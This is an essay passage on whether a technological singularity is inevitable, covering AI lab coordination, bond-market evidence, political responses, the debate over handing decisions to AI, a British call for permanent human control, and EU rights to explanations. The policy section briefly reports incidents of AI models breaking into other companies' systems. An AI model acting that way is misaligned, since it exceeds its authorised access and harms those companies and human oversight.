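Many people in AI now think its development is inevitable. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called what is coming "both turbulent and inevitable." Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who noticed a feeling of "inevitability and helplessness" among people who build AI. She told a reporter that some of them want an outsider to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves.

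This belief can sustain itself. Suppose a company would pause its most dangerous research only if all four of its rivals did too. If it thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to pause, independently of the others, there is a 66 percent chance that all four will. If it thinks each is 50 percent likely, the chance drops to 6 percent, and pausing looks pointless. Its rivals may be making the same calculation, so all five companies could carry on even if they would all rather stop.

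Vinge's argument holds only if companies and countries cannot make a deal and check that others keep it. In July 2026, 1,224 AI workers signed a petition calling for regulation to "pace the frontier", as Semafor reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. In the petition, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao described the problem as one of coordination, since "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the petition and argued that a few institutions should not keep superintelligence to themselves. By November, Meta's own head of AI, Alexandr Wang, was urging the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

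Even Altman does not treat the outcome as settled. The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’* reports that, on the podcast where he announced the singularity, he also said this was a period when the curve "can go one way or another". Someone can believe, without contradiction, that superhuman machines are inevitable and that people will still decide what kind they are.

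### Is there any point in planning?

If the singularity were only a few years away and nobody could know anything about the world after it, saving for retirement or lending money for thirty years would make little sense. Few people say they live this way, but economists can look for signs of it in interest rates.

People who expect to be far richer or dead in twenty years have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Expected growth of 10 percent a year would put real rates near 10 percent.

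Anyone who owns a long-term bond is in effect betting against the singularity arriving soon. A bond that will pay $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, is worth about $55 today if the real interest rate is 2 percent, and less than $6 if it is 10 percent. Investors who seriously expected a singularity soon would sell such bonds, which would push rates up.

Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes some of the rise to spending on AI, which was around 2 percent of GDP a year by September 2026, but he says rates are nowhere near what a singularity would imply. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around the release of major models, and stayed down for weeks. Halperin thinks this would suggest that each release disappointed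 investors. The opposite reading is also possible, because investors frightened by a new model may move money from shares into government bonds, which would also lower yields.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang announced artificial general intelligence, Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 percent. An analyst told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because its new model had put it back in the lead. Investors were apparently responding to which company had the best product rather than to the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

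Spending on data centres is the largest effect the idea might have had, but the spending itself is weak evidence of the idea's influence. Nvidia took in $96 billion in one quarter of 2026, and customers who already use AI heavily would want more computing power even if they had never heard of the singularity. Separating the idea's influence from ordinary demand would take something like an investor's internal papers showing that a forecast of superintelligence had changed a particular decision.

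Surveys suggest that most people expect much less than Altman does. Halperin helped to run one that covered groups from the general public to AI researchers, and most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. That would be a very large effect for one technology, but it is a small fraction of the 10 percent in the more dramatic forecasts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 56 percent of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Axios (2026) described the public mood in May 2026 as an "AI hate wave" and listed worries about jobs, electricity bills, inequality and the environment, but not about AI decisions that people can't understand.

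Surveys have rarely asked whether people will understand AI, but in 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20 percent gave this better than even odds. So the expectation that AI decisions will exceed human understanding is common among researchers, at least for users and for the near future. But the question was about whether a system would correctly explain its own workings, which depends on its opacity and honesty, so a pessimistic answer doesn't mean that the researcher expects a different kind of mind.

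### Acting before the horizon

The same forecast can make people hurry, because if they can't influence what happens after the singularity, they have to act before it. Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare. He complained that his economist friends were still not taking the subject seriously enough.

Some politicians have used the idea to argue for limits on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt construction of AI data centres until strong safeguards are in place, said that AI smarter than people and independent of their control, once seen as science fiction, could soon become real. After Wang warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to ban it and said a ban could not wait until 2027.

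Huang agrees that such talk affects policy, and objects to it for that reason. "Doomer messages causes policy," he said on a podcast, according to Landymore's *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*. Hassabis and Huang both have an interest in believing that such talk matters, since Hassabis uses it to win support for regulation and Huang wants to prevent regulation.

It is hard to tell how much the words themselves influenced people, because alarming events happened at the same time. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that AI companies had been taking rival blueprints for superintelligence to Washington, and that incidents such as models breaking into other companies' systems turned these from thought exercises into an urgent policy fight. A senator who had never heard of Vinge might want tougher rules after reading about the Hugging Face incident. Sanders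 described a fear of losing control, which could happen even with machines that people understood perfectly well.

### Should people hand over decisions?

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that it was common inside Anthropic to think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Rival executives had already attacked the idea without naming Anthropic. Wang had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

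Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit published in full in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He opposed government by AI for the same reason.

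He distinguished government from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view on automating those tasks was "mixed", because it would save many lives but could also eliminate jobs or speed up AI too much. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much.

Some of his earlier remarks gave his critics some support. The Straits Times notes that in February he had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that in 2024 he had predicted AI systems that would be leaders and order humans around. The February remark fits his distinction if he meant particular medical or safety decisions. The 2024 prediction is harder to reconcile with it, though he was not recommending that outcome. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises a different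 objection, that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such machines at all, which nobody has voted on.

Amodei's distinction also becomes harder to apply as the tasks get larger. Dean Ball, who works on long-term questions at OpenAI, described how this might happen in *The Silent Consensus*, an October lecture at Harvard. He imagined a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its money better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, competition will push its owners to let the AI systems run it. Each decision to hand over a task could be sensible, and people might still end up with little influence over the economy. Ball opposes this outcome but believes that many in the industry silently expect it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that his remedies, such as restricting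 knowledge about AI to a trusted few, would leave control with the companies.

Those in this dispute who argued for handing decisions to AI usually said that it decides better or faster. Hardly anyone argued for it on the grounds that people could not understand the decisions. But understanding affects whether keeping a person in charge is useful. Suppose an AI system chooses the right treatment for 95 patients in 100, and a doctor working alone does so for 85. If she overrules the system whenever she disagrees, 85 patients get the right treatment. If she always defers to it, 95 do, but she adds nothing. Now suppose the system explains its choices, which lets her correct three of its five mistakes while wrongly rejecting one good decision. Then 97 patients get the right treatment, more than with either the doctor or the system alone.

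A person who doesn't understand enough to tell an AI's good advice from bad can only make the results worse or approve everything. Amodei seems to accept this point for one kind of decision. He wrote that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely by itself, "without meaningful human supervision or understanding". According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, so how much of that code people still understand is already a practical question.

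In an essay for *The New York Times*, Ezra Klein asked what people would lose even if everything went well. He imagined offering Americans a button that would make China the leading power by a wide margin. They would become richer than ever and get new medicines and cheap energy, but they would barely understand what was happening at the forefront of science or the economy, and they could never take back control. Klein thinks AI's builders hope for a more extreme version of this deal, with AI in China's place. The example is useful because China's leaders are human, so Americans would lose their grasp of events through distance and lack of involvement, even though no mind was beyond theirs.

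### Britain asks for permanent human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improved itself without human direction, which is essentially the intelligence explosion Good described. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI.

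This is the clearest case of a government acting on the expectation of a singularity, and Burnham treated that expectation as a reason to act early. He did not assume that people would be unable to understand the machines. If they were, they would still have control in the sense that a minister could order engineers to shut down a system that none of them understood. But they could not judge the system's proposals and accept only the good ones unless they had some other way to verify them. Disclosure and independent checks could provide that in some cases, because an inspector can compare a system's past decisions with their results without following its reasoning.

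### A legal right to an explanation

European law already assumes that people can explain AI decisions. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The high-risk uses include checking credit, choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The request goes to the bank or employer that used the system, not to the company that built it.

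The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date this right would take effect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. The proposal did not change Article 86, which grants the right, but it would delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Until those rules are in force, it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of the right.

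People in the EU also have an older right under data protection law. It has applied since 2018 and covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this right requires in the case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of how the check had used her data. An explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not.

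The court's answer was much the same as the one in the mortgage example. It asked for a true and useful statement about one decision, not a complete account of the system. The theorems about explanation don't rule out such a statement, even if the system is much better than people at judging credit.

European law would conflict with Vinge's expectation only if a system made decisions that nobody could explain, even partly, in terms the applicant could follow. A lender that could not give a refused applicant an intelligible explanation would be breaking the law, however good its system's decisions were. For such decisions, European lawmakers have accepted the drawback that worried Yampolskiy, that people may miss a better decision because nobody can explain it.
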